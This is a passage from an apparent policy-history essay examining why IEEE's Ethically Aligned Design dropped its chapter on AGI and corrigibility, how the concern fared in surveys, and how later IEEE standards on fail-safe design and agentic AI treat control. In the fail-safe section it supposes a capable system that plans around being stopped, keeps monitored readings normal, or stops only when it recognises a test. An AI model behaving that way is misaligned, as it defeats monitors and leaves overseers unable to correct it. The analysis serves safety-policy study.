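- **Competence** asks creators to specify, and operators to have, the knowledge and skill for safe and effective operation.

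The clause on misuse, taken literally, covers every risk, including loss of control. But its title directs attention to people who misuse a system, whereas the AGI committee worried about systems that behave dangerously while their operators use them as intended. The words "in operation" also exclude training and testing, where the committee wanted precautions to begin. None of the eight principles requires that people be able to correct a system or shut it down.

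IEEE did address human control in the summary of the law chapter, where it called on governments and industry to identify decisions that people should never delegate to machines, and to adopt rules that ensure effective human control over those decisions. This could support strong limits on advanced AI, but it assumes that machines will stay within the limits people set, and the AGI chapter was about machines that might exceed them.

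The edition's vocabulary may have made AGI easier to overlook. IEEE avoided the term "AI" as vague and wrote of "autonomous and intelligent systems" instead. It defined an autonomous system as one that could carry out its tasks despite changes within a given domain. An engineer working from that definition would have no particular reason to think of AGI, which the definition doesn't rule out but which is distinguished by competence across domains.

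### Why IEEE left it out

IEEE's explanation is believable for the extended reality chapter, which appeared the following year. It is less satisfying for the AGI chapter, which was one of the original eight and had been through two rounds of comment. Four of the five chapters added in version 2 were ready for the First Edition, so a lack of time to write a draft can't explain the AGI chapter's absence. Something must have delayed its revision or review, and IEEE did not say which.

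Whether the committee submitted its revision late or the reviewers held the chapter back affects how the omission counts as evidence of dilution. If the committee was late, the most likely reason is that Malo Bourgon, Richard Mallah and their fellow volunteers had more pressing things to do. In that case, people who worked on AI risk gave the guide low priority, rather than being pushed out by nearer-term issues. If they delivered on time and the reviewers held the chapter back, IEEE was responsible. Dated drafts or minutes of the review could settle this, but the published account of the process contains neither.

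Reviewers would have had a fair reason to hesitate. Maturity was one of their criteria, and the chapter asked every team to make its systems corrigible when researchers did not yet know how. But some of its other recommendations needed no new research. A company could have set up a review board in 2019, or decided in advance which results would trigger a special review. IEEE could in principle have published those recommendations and left the others as candidates.

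Controversy is another possible cause, and the neutrality criterion gave reviewers a way to act on it. This explanation fits the weapons chapter well, because the committee had taken a position on human control during a political dispute. AGI was contentious because experts disagreed about whether it was a real prospect, and the word "alleged" suggests that this doubt influenced whoever edited the 2017 summary. But extended reality caused no comparable dispute and missed the same edition. Controversy may therefore have delayed only some of the chapters, with "timing" given as a tactful reason for all three.

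A consensus rule could have had the same effect without anyone wanting to suppress the subject. When a proposal needs broad agreement, members who think AGI is a fantasy can block it by not agreeing. How much this mattered depends on who was to vote, which is unclear from IEEE's plan. In one place the committees vote on candidate recommendations, and in another the members of the whole initiative do. The AGI committee would probably have approved its own proposals. A vote of the whole initiative would have included many people with no interest in the subject and some who, like the critics of version 1, thought it was harmful to raise it.

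There is little sign that IEEE's leaders were hostile to the topic. Mallah sat on the initiative's executive committee in 2019, as did Monique Morrow, who co-chaired the extended reality committee, so two of the three missing chapters had a chair among the project's leaders. IEEE could have left the AGI committee out of the acknowledgements if it had wanted to bury the topic, but it still listed the committee with the others and described its work as ongoing.

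The most likely explanation is that the AGI chapter was harder to get through review than the chapters on data or law, and that its committee did not get it through by the deadline. IEEE published the First Edition without the chapter rather than delay it. It also left out the chapters on weapons and extended reality, so it evidently thought a guide to AI ethics could do without all three for now.

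## The case that the guide gave the concern standing among engineers

The AGI chapter had been public for more than two years when IEEE left it out of the First Edition, and the record can be used to argue that it did some good in that time. People from AI-risk organisations wrote the chapter, a professional body with over 400,000 members published it, and engineers who would have ignored a paper from MIRI read the same ideas in a document from a source they trusted.

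### Why the messenger might matter

In October 2016, two months before version 1 came out, MIRI (2016) held a public question session on the Effective Altruism Forum. Asked whether academics still avoided mentioning the institute, its executive director, Nate Soares, replied that a number of AI researchers, some quite prominent, had largely agreed with concerns about AI safety for some time but had felt uncomfortable saying so until very recently. Those researchers already knew the arguments but lacked a respectable way to raise the subject. An IEEE chapter could give them one even if it changed nobody's mind.

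MIRI also believed that other organisations could reach sceptics better than it could. Rob Bensinger, answering for MIRI in the same session, thought OpenAI was better placed to spread the basic idea that long-run AI risk is serious, which made MIRI more confident in its plan to scale back its own outreach. IEEE was further from the AI-risk movement than OpenAI, so by the same reasoning it might have been even better at reaching engineers.

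Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, made a related argument in 2017. He warned that outside rules may lead AI researchers to look for ways around them. He put more faith in measures that make researchers want to build safe AI, such as social norms and groups of researchers who openly promote safety. A voluntary guide from a professional body is at least similar to these measures.

Winfield, who was part of the initiative, also valued IEEE's name. He was delighted to see IEEE take up AI ethics because it had international "reach and traction", while most earlier efforts had been national. He also thought the work would need influential advocates, and was pleased that diplomats and people from the United Nations and the US State Department were taking part. But he was talking about the whole guide, and his later writing suggests that he did not hope for the same result from the AGI chapter.

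### The people behind the chapter

In version 1, IEEE listed six members of the AGI committee as of 13 December 2016.

| Member | Position listed |
|---|---|
| Malo Bourgon (co-chair) | Chief operating officer, MIRI |
| Richard Mallah (co-chair) | Head of AI projects at the Future of Life Institute; also in charge of advanced analytics at the company Cambridge Semantics |
| Paul Christiano | Doctoral student in theoretical computer science, University of California, Berkeley |
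| Bart Selman | Professor of computer science, Cornell University |
| Carrick Flynn | Research assistant, Future of Humanity Institute, University of Oxford |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Associate professor and director of a cyber security laboratory, University of Louisville |

Three of the six had posts at organisations that work on AI risk, and the others were familiar with the subject. Christiano had collaborated with MIRI for years and had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which explains why the chapter relied on that paper so heavily. Selman had co-chaired the 2009 panel that recorded scepticism about an intelligence explosion. Listing him probably did more for the chapter's credibility among academics than listing another person from MIRI would have.

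In the committee list on page 120, only Mallah's entry includes a job in industry. The committee knew its subject well, but an engineer who checked the list would have seen AI-risk specialists and academics using IEEE's platform, and few working engineers raising a concern of their own. The case that the guide gave the concern standing is therefore strongest for readers who saw the cover but didn't check the list.

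Mallah had been involved from the start. *Richard Mallah*, a Future of Life Institute staff biography, puts him on the initiative's founding team from December 2015, four months before the public launch. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Newman, 2017), a set of slides from the IEEE Standards Association, dates the first discussions of the project to late 2015.

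People who worried about catastrophe also sat on other committees. Mallah chaired the one on autonomous weapons, whose members included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had argued publicly for work on AI safety. Bourgon and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, were on the committee about embedding values in machines. Huw Price, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Shahar Avin, all from Cambridge, helped write the general principles. Most of them would not have needed to join these committees if the only purpose had been to get one chapter printed.

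MIRI (2016) reported in its newsletter that Bourgon had moderated a workshop on general AI and superintelligence at the initiative's first meeting. That appears to have been the meeting in The Hague at the end of August, where more people worked on the chapter than are on the committee list. IEEE published the chapter less than four months later.

### How AI-risk groups received it

MIRI's newsletter welcomed version 1 as big news, but readers on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI risk, were more divided. In the discussion thread *IEEE released the first draft of their AI ethics guide*, one reader was startled to find a section on AGI and superintelligence that drew on Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Omohundro. Another had expected worse, given what many academic AI experts had said in response to safety arguments over the previous few years.

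A third pointed to the committee list and remarked that people underestimate how much showing up matters. Someone from CSER replied that they, Price and Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute had attended the Hague workshop, which worked on the section and endorsed it. The important thing, they wrote, was that a good section on long-term safety had appeared in "a major IEEE output". The writer was most likely Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom CSER named as its executive director in its account of the Asilomar conference, though Avin, then a postdoctoral researcher at CSER, also fits the description.

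That comment, from someone who had helped with the work, is the closest thing to a contemporary statement of the favourable case. The writer also joked about being confident that the section "would have been terrible" without these people. So at least one participant was comparing the chapter with a bad IEEE chapter on AGI, rather than with no chapter at all. On that comparison, the effort was partly defensive, because a chapter in the same guide that called superintelligence a fantasy, or treated it as robots turning evil, could have done real harm.

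Others in the thread were unimpressed. One thought parts of the guide were laughably bad and worried that people would take it less seriously as a result. Another saw a collection of buzzwords driven by a desire to regulate, and mocked a proposal for police officers to give workshops on safe AI. This is a real problem for the argument that the guide gave the concern standing, because weak chapters in a broad document damage the reputation of strong ones as well as benefiting from it, and the AGI committee had no control over what the law or economics committees wrote.

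### What engineers took from it

The clearest sign of uptake is in The Morning Paper, Adrian Colyer's blog, which summarised computing research for software developers. In March 2017 Colyer covered the first five of version 1's eight chapters, including the fourth, on AGI, but not the later one on weapons. He passed on the AGI chapter's main points without irony: the need for a safety mindset, the difficulty of adding safety late, and the example of the brain, which nobody could easily re-engineer. He referred readers to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and mentioned that it was on his list to cover.

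Just as the argument describes, a technical reader picked up the guide because it came from IEEE, found the chapter on advanced AI among the others, and relayed it to other technical readers as ordinary engineering advice. But Colyer wrote only a few sentences of his own about the AGI chapter, to link quotations. He responded more strongly to other topics. He argued with the committee about embedded values, asking what happens when a community's norms are bad, and he ended his discussion of personal data with a plea for regulation and a picture of future generations looking back in horror.

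Version 1's general principles included a line, picked out by Colyer, requiring that AI systems be verifiably "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime". The Asilomar Principles, which came out of a meeting a few weeks later, use the same phrase, and the next principle on their list, about finding out why a system caused harm, also closely matches one in the guide. Both documents may have taken the wording from an earlier text, but Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped with IEEE's general principles and both went to Asilomar. If the wording did come from the guide, then the guide influenced a document on AI safety, which readers would not expect of a text said to have buried the subject.

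By 2018, researchers on AGI safety were citing version 2's chapter as an example of professional organisations taking the lead on policy. These researchers were already convinced of the concern, so their citations are weak evidence of what engineers in general thought. But they did use IEEE's involvement to present their subject as one that established institutions took seriously, and so drew on the standing it gave the concern, even if their audience was small.

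An article in *Computer*, the IEEE Computer Society's magazine, is evidence against this case. *Standardizing Ethical Design for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Bryson and Winfield, 2017) introduced the guide to the magazine's readers. Joanna Bryson is a computer scientist who studies AI and ethics, and Winfield co-chaired the guide's committee on general principles. Before discussing the guide, they reviewed some common fears about AI to see which were realistic. The first was that AI might take over our resources, outcompete us and drive us extinct. They put it among the "most sensational" fears and gave it one paragraph.

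They argued that machines already surpass people at arithmetic, chess, Go, lip-reading and much else without developing any ambition, and that books have outdone human memory for centuries without threatening anybody. They concluded that intelligence alone is no more of a direct threat than strength alone. They were more worried about political polarisation and the use of personal data to predict and control people.

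The AGI committee could have answered this, because its argument did not depend on ambition. It held that a system with a dull objective would still favour plans that gain resources and keep it running, if it could plan far enough ahead. A chess program cannot plan that far, and a book cannot plan at all, so these examples show only that skill at a task can exist without long-range planning, not what happens when a system has both. Bryson and Winfield had defined intelligence very broadly, as doing the right thing at the right time, and even counted plants as intelligent. That definition leaves out the features that worried the committee, so it naturally makes intelligence seem harmless.

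On the next page they listed the AGI chapter by title among the guide's eight subjects but said nothing about its contents. They described four standards projects under way, on ethical design, transparency, privacy and algorithmic bias, and spent the rest of the article on transparency, which both were involved in. An IEEE member who read only this article would have learned that the guide had a chapter on superintelligence and that a co-chair from another committee thought the best-known reason for including such a chapter was mistaken.

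Blaming that on the guide's breadth would be unfair, because Bryson and Winfield held their own views and could have published them had the chapter never existed. But the argument that the guide gave the concern standing assumes that IEEE's name carried some endorsement, and Winfield, a leading member of the initiative, did not endorse the chapter when writing for IEEE's own readers. He was an insider, unlike Artificial General Intelligence Inc., which accused IEEE of spreading hype and fear.

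### What surveys of researchers can show

If the guide made AI risk more respectable, researchers' survey answers might have changed after it appeared. Katja Grace has led the longest series of surveys of AI researchers, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The first took place in mid-2016, a few months before version 1 of the guide, so it provides a baseline. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, described the 2024 results as coming soon.

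In that first round, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that machines able to outdo people at every task would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, with human extinction as the example. The median was still 5% in 2022 and 2023. In those rounds, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues also asked directly about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and the median was again 5% in both years. Researchers' opinion of extreme risk seems to have barely changed in seven years.

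Many researchers could have raised their estimates without changing the median, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers. In the same surveys, the share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had rose from about half in 2016 to about 70% in 2022 and 2023. That question is a closer measure of the concern's standing, since a researcher can think disaster unlikely and still consider work on preventing it respectable.

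The surveys cannot show that the guide contributed to that rise. Grace and colleagues ran no round between 2016 and 2022. All three versions of the guide came out in that gap, but large language models also arrived then, and several well-publicised books appeared. The surveys recruited people who had published at leading AI conferences, whereas IEEE's members are mostly engineers in other fields. Different people answered each time, and the surveys did not ask where they had first come across the idea.

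Even a successful chapter would have barely changed the survey results. If one respondent in twenty had read it and each had raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by ten percentage points as a result, a remarkable effect for seven pages, the average across all respondents would have risen by half a point. In 2023 the average answer to the main extinction question was 16.2%, from 1,321 people, and a change in wording could easily move it by more than half a point. When Grace and colleagues asked another group about extinction caused by a failure to control AI, the median was 10%, double the median for the main question, even though that is only one of the ways AI might cause extinction.

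Who is asked matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to the audience of an event at Harvard and got an average of 50.5% before the event. The audience had chosen to come, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023, so we can infer little about researchers from the figure. The method is more useful. Someone could have measured the chapter's effect by questioning the same people before and after they read it, ideally with a second group who read a different chapter. There is no sign that anyone tried this.

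The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This could mean that engineers would worry more if a trusted source explained the problem to them, but it could equally mean that people who are already worried are more likely to read about it.

One result in the same survey counts against the view that the chapter reached far. Only 21% of the 111 experts had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the usual name for the chapter's central argument, about resources and shutdown, which the AGI committee had set out in 2016, about eight years before the survey. Some of the experts may have known the idea under another name, and few of them may have opened the guide.

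The newest figures are for a milder outcome than Grace's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel in May and June 2026 about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record at predicting events) gave it 70%. A power grid fault could cause an accident of that size without superintelligence, so comparing these figures with Grace's does not show how estimates have changed over time.

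### The disclaimer, the omission and rival influences

Readers seem to have ignored IEEE's disclaimer that the guide was neither a standard nor an IEEE position, which could otherwise have left the chapter with little of IEEE's authority. The LessWrong thread's title attributes the guide to IEEE, the CSER commenter called it an IEEE output, and Colyer told his readers that the IEEE had put it out. Bryson and Winfield were more careful and called it a discussion document, but they had worked on it.

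The disclaimer would have mattered more at work. An engineer who wanted a secure test environment for a risky system could show a manager the chapter, and the manager could answer that IEEE didn't require one. This kind of standing helps a person raise a subject but is much less help in winning an argument about the budget.

The 2019 First Edition, the one IEEE's board endorsed, omitted the chapter, so anyone who came to the guide through that edition never saw it. The omission probably did not damage the subject's reputation directly, since only someone who compared the editions would notice it, and most people who did so already cared about AGI. But it limits the favourable case to a little over two years of drafts, and version 2's call to "de-stigmatize" safety work shows that the committee thought the first draft had not removed the stigma.

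Rival influences are a bigger problem, because there were so many and some had a far larger audience among AI researchers. When Soares explained why researchers had begun to speak up, he suggested that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* marked the turning point and that the Future of Life Institute's 2015 conference had helped quite a bit. Both came before version 1. In the weeks around version 1's release, MIRI reported that a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and an Oxford researcher had joined Google DeepMind's safety team, and that the heads of leading AI projects had appeared on a panel about superintelligence at Asilomar. By CSER's count, more than 1,500 people signed the principles from that meeting. MIRI also noted that the World Economic Forum's 2017 report on global risks discussed the possibility of an AGI improving itself into a superintelligence. Even the first of Grace's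 surveys was an influence, since AI Impacts ranks it as the sixteenth most discussed paper in the world in 2017.

The order of these events suggests that the guide was more a result of the subject's new respectability than a cause of it. A committee chaired by people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute would have been hard to imagine at IEEE in 2009. It was possible by 2016 because prominent scientists had already spoken up. The chapter may then have made the subject a little more respectable among people who would never go to Asilomar or read a machine learning paper. IEEE has many such members, in fields such as power systems, telecommunications and medical devices. The cover would have mattered most to them, but none of the surveys included them.

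## The case that nearer issues buried the concern

Most engineers in power systems, telecommunications or medical devices know IEEE through its standards for building and testing things, and few have time to read a whole ethics guide. Any effect EAD had on their work would probably come through the standards that grew out of it. On the unfavourable reading, subjects such as personal data had an advantage over the control of advanced AI at every stage between EAD and those standards, so the AGI committee's concern had little lasting effect. The evidence for this is what IEEE wrote about its process and what its working groups later produced.

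### How a broad guide could crowd out one subject

The argument starts with IEEE's decision to cover the ethics of all autonomous and intelligent systems and to let anyone take part. Participants brought their own subjects, and the number of chapter-writing committees grew from eight to thirteen in a year. The tables of contents show this growth and the fall in the AGI chapter's share of the guide.

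IEEE's many committees needed principles that suited all of them. In *General Principles*, the opening chapter of version 1, the committee sought to identify concerns that apply to every type of AI and autonomous system. Its examples were care robots, driverless cars, medical diagnosis systems, personal assistants and chatbots, all of which existed in some form in 2016. A principle that has to fit both a chatbot and a care robot can require transparency or accountability, but it is unlikely to cover resistance to shutdown, which no chatbot of the time could have attempted. The committee's aim is documented, but its effect on the attention given to AGI is an inference, and some evidence counts against it. In 2019 IEEE made control over personal data a General Principle, although a welding robot handles no personal data, so a subject that did not fit every machine could still get its own principle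 if enough people wanted one.

IEEE then moved from principles to standards. In version 2, it gave the initiative the goal of recommending standards based on EAD, and expected people to select parts of the guide for its formal processes. IEEE Transmitter (2017), an IEEE news site, said the new standards would let organisations demonstrate that their products met a high ethical level. That is easiest for a product that already exists and can be tested, so personal data and biased algorithms were better suited to standards than AGI was. But IEEE does not seem to have stated a preference for such issues anywhere, and the only way to check whether it had one is to look at the standards projects.

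The argument also depends on engineers paying more attention to subjects that have standards. This is plausible, since a standard can end up in a contract or a purchasing rule, but nobody seems to have measured this effect for the P7000 series.

### What became of the eleven projects

IEEE listed eleven projects in version 2. IP-Watch (2017) had published the announcement of the newest ones a few weeks earlier. The table shows how IEEE describes each project and where it stood in late 2026, based mainly on IEEE's portfolio of AI standards.

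| Project | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| P7000, ethical concerns in design | processes for organisations | published 2021 |
| P7001, transparency | measurable, testable levels | published 2021 |
| P7002, data privacy | requirements for a process | published 2022 |
| P7003, algorithmic bias | processes and methods | published January 2025 |
| P7004, child and student data | governance methods | still a project |
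| P7005, employer data | methods for handling staff data | published 2021 |
| P7006, personal data AI agent | individual access to and control of data | missing from IEEE's lists |
| P7007, ethically driven robots | formal definitions of concepts | published November 2021 |
| P7008, nudging | design processes | still a draft |
| P7009, fail-safe design | methods and tools | published July 2024 |
| P7010, well-being | measures of a system's impact | published 2020 |

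Four of the eleven projects are about data (P7002, P7004, P7005 and P7006), and the First Edition also credits four projects to the committee on personal data. Katryna Dow, who co-chaired that committee, also chaired P7006, according to IEEE's *Standard for Personal Data Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agent* (2017), the form that authorised the project. P7010 has the same subject as the well-being committee, and Alan Winfield worked on both P7001 and the committee on general principles, but the AGI committee has no project.

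So far the list supports the crowding-out argument. But the personal data committee, which seems to have benefited most, finished a smaller share of its standards than the others. IEEE has published two of the four data standards and six of the other seven. P7004 is still in progress, under an authorisation that IEEE's *Standard for Child and Student Data Governance* dates to June 2020. P7006's authorisation expired at the end of 2021, and the project is also missing from a second list, IEEE's *Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (AIS)*, so it has probably lapsed.

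P7006 counts against the claim that standards go only to subjects with existing products. DataEthics' *IEEE New Standards Project* describes a personal AI agent that would negotiate with other machines on its owner's behalf and decide what they could learn about the owner. Hardly anyone had such an agent in 2017, but IEEE approved the project anyway. It also let the P7008 group include nudges "that could be created" in its definition of nudges, which are subtle attempts to steer a user's behaviour or feelings. A speculative technology could evidently get a project, though neither P7006 nor P7008 has produced a standard in nine years.

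A standard did not need testable requirements either. P7001 offers measurable levels of transparency, but P7000, P7002 and P7003 mostly describe processes for an organisation to follow. Horizon's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!* describes the bias standard as a seven-year journey, so work on a current and popular subject was slow too.

Someone had to propose each project and then run it for years without pay. Anyone could join IEEE's working groups for free, and members of the initiative could suggest projects, but there is no sign that the AGI committee ever suggested one. Its members may have thought the research too young or had better uses for their time. In either case, nearer issues did not displace an AGI standard, because nobody had proposed one.

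### The fail-safe standard

P7009 is the project closest to the AGI chapter. IEEE doesn't credit any EAD committee with it, but it came from people near the top of the initiative. The authorisation form, IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), lists the submitter's address as that of John Havens, the initiative's executive director. Danit Gal chaired the working group and was on the initiative's executive committee by 2019. The main sponsor was the Reliability Society, which works on keeping equipment running and making it fail harmlessly.

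According to the form, a system that keeps running after a malfunction can harm users, society and the environment, so developers and operators need clear criteria for safely ending a failed or compromised operation. The group planned procedures for "measuring, testing, and certifying" how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong. The form does not mention AGI or superintelligence. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2021) lists the sources of failure as environmental stress, a system's poor model of its surroundings, and worn components. A poor model of the surroundings is close to the distributional shift that the AGI committee had warned about.

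IEEE expected about thirty people to work on the standard and to submit it for final approval in October 2019. IEEE (2024) did not approve it until May 2024 and published it that July, seven years after the project began. Its summary of the finished standard repeats the plan for a technical baseline of methods and tools but leaves out the sentence about measuring and certifying, so the final version may not include the scale from weak to strong.

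Ken Wallace, the working group's current chair, calls the standard a "requirement-based framework" in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, where he introduces the literature the group had drawn on, a collection that had grown to 505 sources. The search terms include word stems for failure, harm, monitoring and tolerable risk, but none for AGI, superintelligence, corrigibility or shutdown. Wallace warns that the terms were only a starting point and that listing a source does not mean it influenced the standard. Still, the terms suggest that the group was working from ordinary safety engineering.

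A fail-safe mechanism has to detect that something is wrong, put the machine into a state where it can do little harm, and keep it there. For example, if the distance sensor on a warehouse robot starts giving impossible readings, a monitor detects them, and the robot brakes, lowers its load, and stays still until a technician resets it. An engineer can check the mechanism by feeding the robot false readings a thousand times and counting how often it stops.

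The AGI committee worried about a system whose parts all worked but which competently pursued the wrong objective. A monitor that looks for malfunctions would find nothing to report. If the system could also plan around being stopped, it might keep the monitored readings normal, or stop whenever it recognised a test. A thousand successful stops would then be little evidence of what it would do when stopping would really set back its objective.

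IEEE set no upper limit on capability in the scope of P7009, so a developer could apply the standard to a very advanced system and would be safer with a tested stopping mechanism than without one. The standard partly covers one of the AGI committee's five goals, that systems should fail gracefully when conditions change, but it is of little help with corrigibility.

The same working group has since started an extension that comes a little closer to addressing catastrophic risk. In November 2024, IEEE approved P7009.1, *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, a project on how to intervene when a system behaves anomalously. Anomalous behaviour need not involve a broken part, so a capable system pursuing the wrong objective could qualify if someone noticed. But the project covers systems already in operation, and Wallace's search terms for it, such as "near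 miss" and "root cause analysis", come from the study of accidents. Learning from accidents depends on people surviving the first one, which the AGI committee did not take for granted.

### Two recommendations followed from 2016

In version 1, the personal data committee wanted people to be able to define, access and manage their own data, and the AGI committee wanted every team to make its systems corrigible. These were both candidate recommendations with the same standing, and they appeared in neighbouring chapters.

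IEEE's treatment of personal data and corrigibility diverged within months. In March 2017, when it had only just stopped taking comments on version 1, IEEE approved P7006, a standards project on personal data agents. By the time version 2 came out, personal data had four standards projects and was listed first among the "Objectives" in the summary, where IEEE called consent over data use "a fundamental need". Corrigibility had no project. In the same summary, IEEE came closest to the subject when it warned that the behaviour of very capable systems would become "difficult to correct", but it did not ask developers to make them correctable.

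The First Edition put data agency third among its eight General Principles and gave personal data a 14-page chapter. It dropped the AGI chapter, and corrigibility with it. IEEE has since produced standards on privacy processes and on employers' use of staff data, but both tell organisations how to behave and give individuals no tool of their own. P7006 would have provided one, but it has disappeared. The closest replacement is IEEE 7012, which covers machine-readable privacy terms that a person can propose and a machine can agree to. IEEE's *PARs Under Development* lists it as a 2025 standard. Data agency therefore took about nine years to go from a recommendation to something a person could use directly, and no IEEE work on corrigibility has reached that stage.

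The data recommendation had support from outside IEEE. The European Union's data protection regulation took effect in May 2018, so companies had to address the subject whatever IEEE did. There was also commercial interest in it. Dow's address on the P7006 form is at Meeco, a personal data company. In 2018, no law required a corrigible system, and no company had one to sell. These differences would have existed even if each committee had published separately, so the contrast between the two recommendations is weaker evidence against the broad guide than it first appears.

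The data projects would be stronger evidence that nearer issues buried the concern if they had used up something a corrigibility project needed. The P7000 series had no fixed number of places. It grew from eleven projects to fourteen by 2019, and IEEE was still adding to it in 2026. Each working group also found its own volunteers, and someone drawn to student data would probably not have worked on shutdown incentives instead. The groups did share IEEE's staff and publicity, and may have competed for those to some extent.

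### IEEE's work on advanced AI since 2019

For several years after the First Edition, IEEE seems to have started nothing on the AGI chapter's subject. In September 2023, ten months after the release of ChatGPT, it approved P3395, *Standard for the Implementation of Safeguards, Controls, and Preventive Techniques*, whose stated scope is "malicious use, AI race, organizational risks, and rogue AI's". Those are also the four headings of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2023 paper from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on extinction risk. The project addressed catastrophic risk more openly than the AGI chapter had, and it was outside the ethics series, under the Computer Society's committee on AI standards.

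The working group's members had other priorities. *AI Horizon Scanning* (Cortês, Liddle et al., 2024) sets out the areas that ten of them thought important. About one of its more than thirty pages covers AGI and "doom thinking". The group's chair, Marina Cortês, is an astrophysicist. Some of the authors, writing as physicists, believed that AGI posed no immediate risk. They suggested, without giving evidence, that long-term thinking about AGI apocalypses "might be preventing the addressing of the real dangers" of existing AI. This reverses the crowding-out argument, because the distant risk displaces the nearer ones.

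They also compared fears about AI with fears about radio, which pundits had expected first to bring world peace and then to end democracy. The comparison is a fair warning about confident forecasts, but it does little to answer the AGI committee's argument, because a radio has no objective and cannot plan. On timing, they mentioned a claim by the founders of the ARC Prize, a contest built on reasoning puzzles, that progress towards AGI had stalled. That claim has not held up, as AI has advanced a great deal since then. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had criticised several arguments against AGI arriving soon, and they answered that even if those arguments were weak, it would not follow that AGI was near.

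Cortês and colleagues did give a lot of attention to another form of large-scale harm, cascade failures, in which one fault spreads through connected systems. They used the faulty CrowdStrike security update of July 2024 to illustrate what AI might do to critical infrastructure. A failure of that kind could be catastrophic without any AGI. The project therefore kept some interest in catastrophe, but "rogue AI's" got far less room in the group's first paper than the scope had led readers to expect. The paper presents its authors' views, not IEEE's, and P3395 is still unfinished, so the standard may turn out differently.

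IEEE also renewed the Global Initiative after its executive committee agreed on a new version in 2023. For the Global Initiative 2.0, IEEE promised a "Safety First Principle", a community of "AI Safety Champions", toolkits for different sectors, and a look at new standards for generative AI. It also planned a report arguing that AI governance should build safety in from the start instead of just reducing risks. This sounds like the AGI committee's advice to make systems safe by design. But IEEE singled out disinformation as the urgent danger, and the stated goals do not mention AGI. The group's page says that people often misunderstand the word "safety" outside reliability engineering. The initiative now uses the word prominently, in a sense broad enough to cover nearly everything in the 2019 guide.

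Recent standards projects deal with systems much closer to those the AGI committee described. P7022, which IEEE approved in March 2026, concerns generative and agentic AI in businesses. Agentic AI carries out tasks rather than only answering questions. IEEE's *Standard for Requirements and Evaluation Criteria* lists failures such as inappropriate use of tools and tasks done in an unintended order. It calls for people to verify outputs, for records that link each prompt to the resulting action, and for a system to pass a case to a person when its confidence is low. But it excludes "multi-step autonomous planning controls, or corrective agent behavior mechanisms". The committee's imagined system was dangerous because it planned over many steps, and corrigibility is about correcting an agent's behaviour.

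Other projects have similar limits. P3953, approved in February 2026, covers the safety and reliability of large language models, including ways to keep a model within bounds, but excludes users who intend to commit crimes with one. P3931 covers registries where AI agents can find one another and the detection of false or malicious descriptions in them, but not trust scores or shared governance. IEEE's *Standard for Risk Management Guidelines for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, from December 2024, covers the risks organisations face when building or using generative AI. A standards group has good reasons to keep its scope narrow, and another project can take up what one leaves out. Even so, IEEE had no finished standard on controlling capable agents in late 2026.

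IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* exists to continue the work of the well-being chapter and the P7010 standard, but the AGI chapter has no such successor.

### How well the replies hold up

IEEE's defenders can argue that it could hardly have written requirements for systems that did not exist. This is convincing for corrigibility in 2017, because nobody yet knew how to achieve it, so nobody could have followed a standard that required it. The defence is less convincing for the chapter's advice on organisations. A standard on review boards, with triggers set in advance, would have been a process standard like P7000, and companies could have followed it with the systems they already had. The defence has also weakened with time, because AI agents are now in wide use and P7022 still leaves out the controls that matter most to the AGI committee's argument.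 The science of controlling agents remains unsettled, which may be reason enough for a group that wants to finish its standard to omit those controls.

IEEE also dropped the chapters on extended reality and autonomous weapons in 2019, although both concerned technology nearer than AGI. Shops were already selling virtual reality headsets. If IEEE had favoured subjects for their nearness, it should have kept these two. Their omission suggests that agreement and readiness counted for more, at least in that edition. Proponents of the crowding-out argument can reply that a broad guide favours whatever most committees readily accept, whether near or distant. That version fits the facts better, but it no longer rests on a simple contrast between present and future harms.

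The reply about other channels bears on how much was at stake, because safety researchers did not depend on IEEE to develop their ideas. Yampolskiy (2015), a member of the AGI committee, had already posted the abstract of a journal survey of responses to catastrophic risk from AGI, published two years before version 1. The survey sorted the proposals into changes to society, outside constraints on an AGI's behaviour, and designs that would make an AGI safe from within. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox had called for a new science of safety engineering and argued that trying to limit the harm by constraining an AI's behaviour was misguided. By that standard, P7009 would have disappointed them even with the AGI committee's name on it, since a fail-safe mechanism is mostly an outside constraint.

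These channels kept the research going whatever happened to EAD. They did much less for an engineer at a medical device company, who was unlikely to read a survey of AGI risk but might have to follow an IEEE standard. IEEE was nearly the only channel for that engineer, and after 2019 its advice was about privacy, bias, transparency and machines that fail safely when a part breaks.

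## Long-term risk in other ethics frameworks of the period

If IEEE's guide lost its AGI chapter because of its breadth, other broad guides should have lost similar material. A researcher for the organisation AlgorithmWatch began collecting AI ethics guidelines in May 2019 and had found 109, from 95 bodies, by that October, according to an article from FIfF, a German association of computing professionals. Three sets are especially useful for comparison, because an AI-risk organisation convened the people behind one, a mixed panel of experts wrote another, and governments negotiated the third.

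### Asilomar's separate part for the long term

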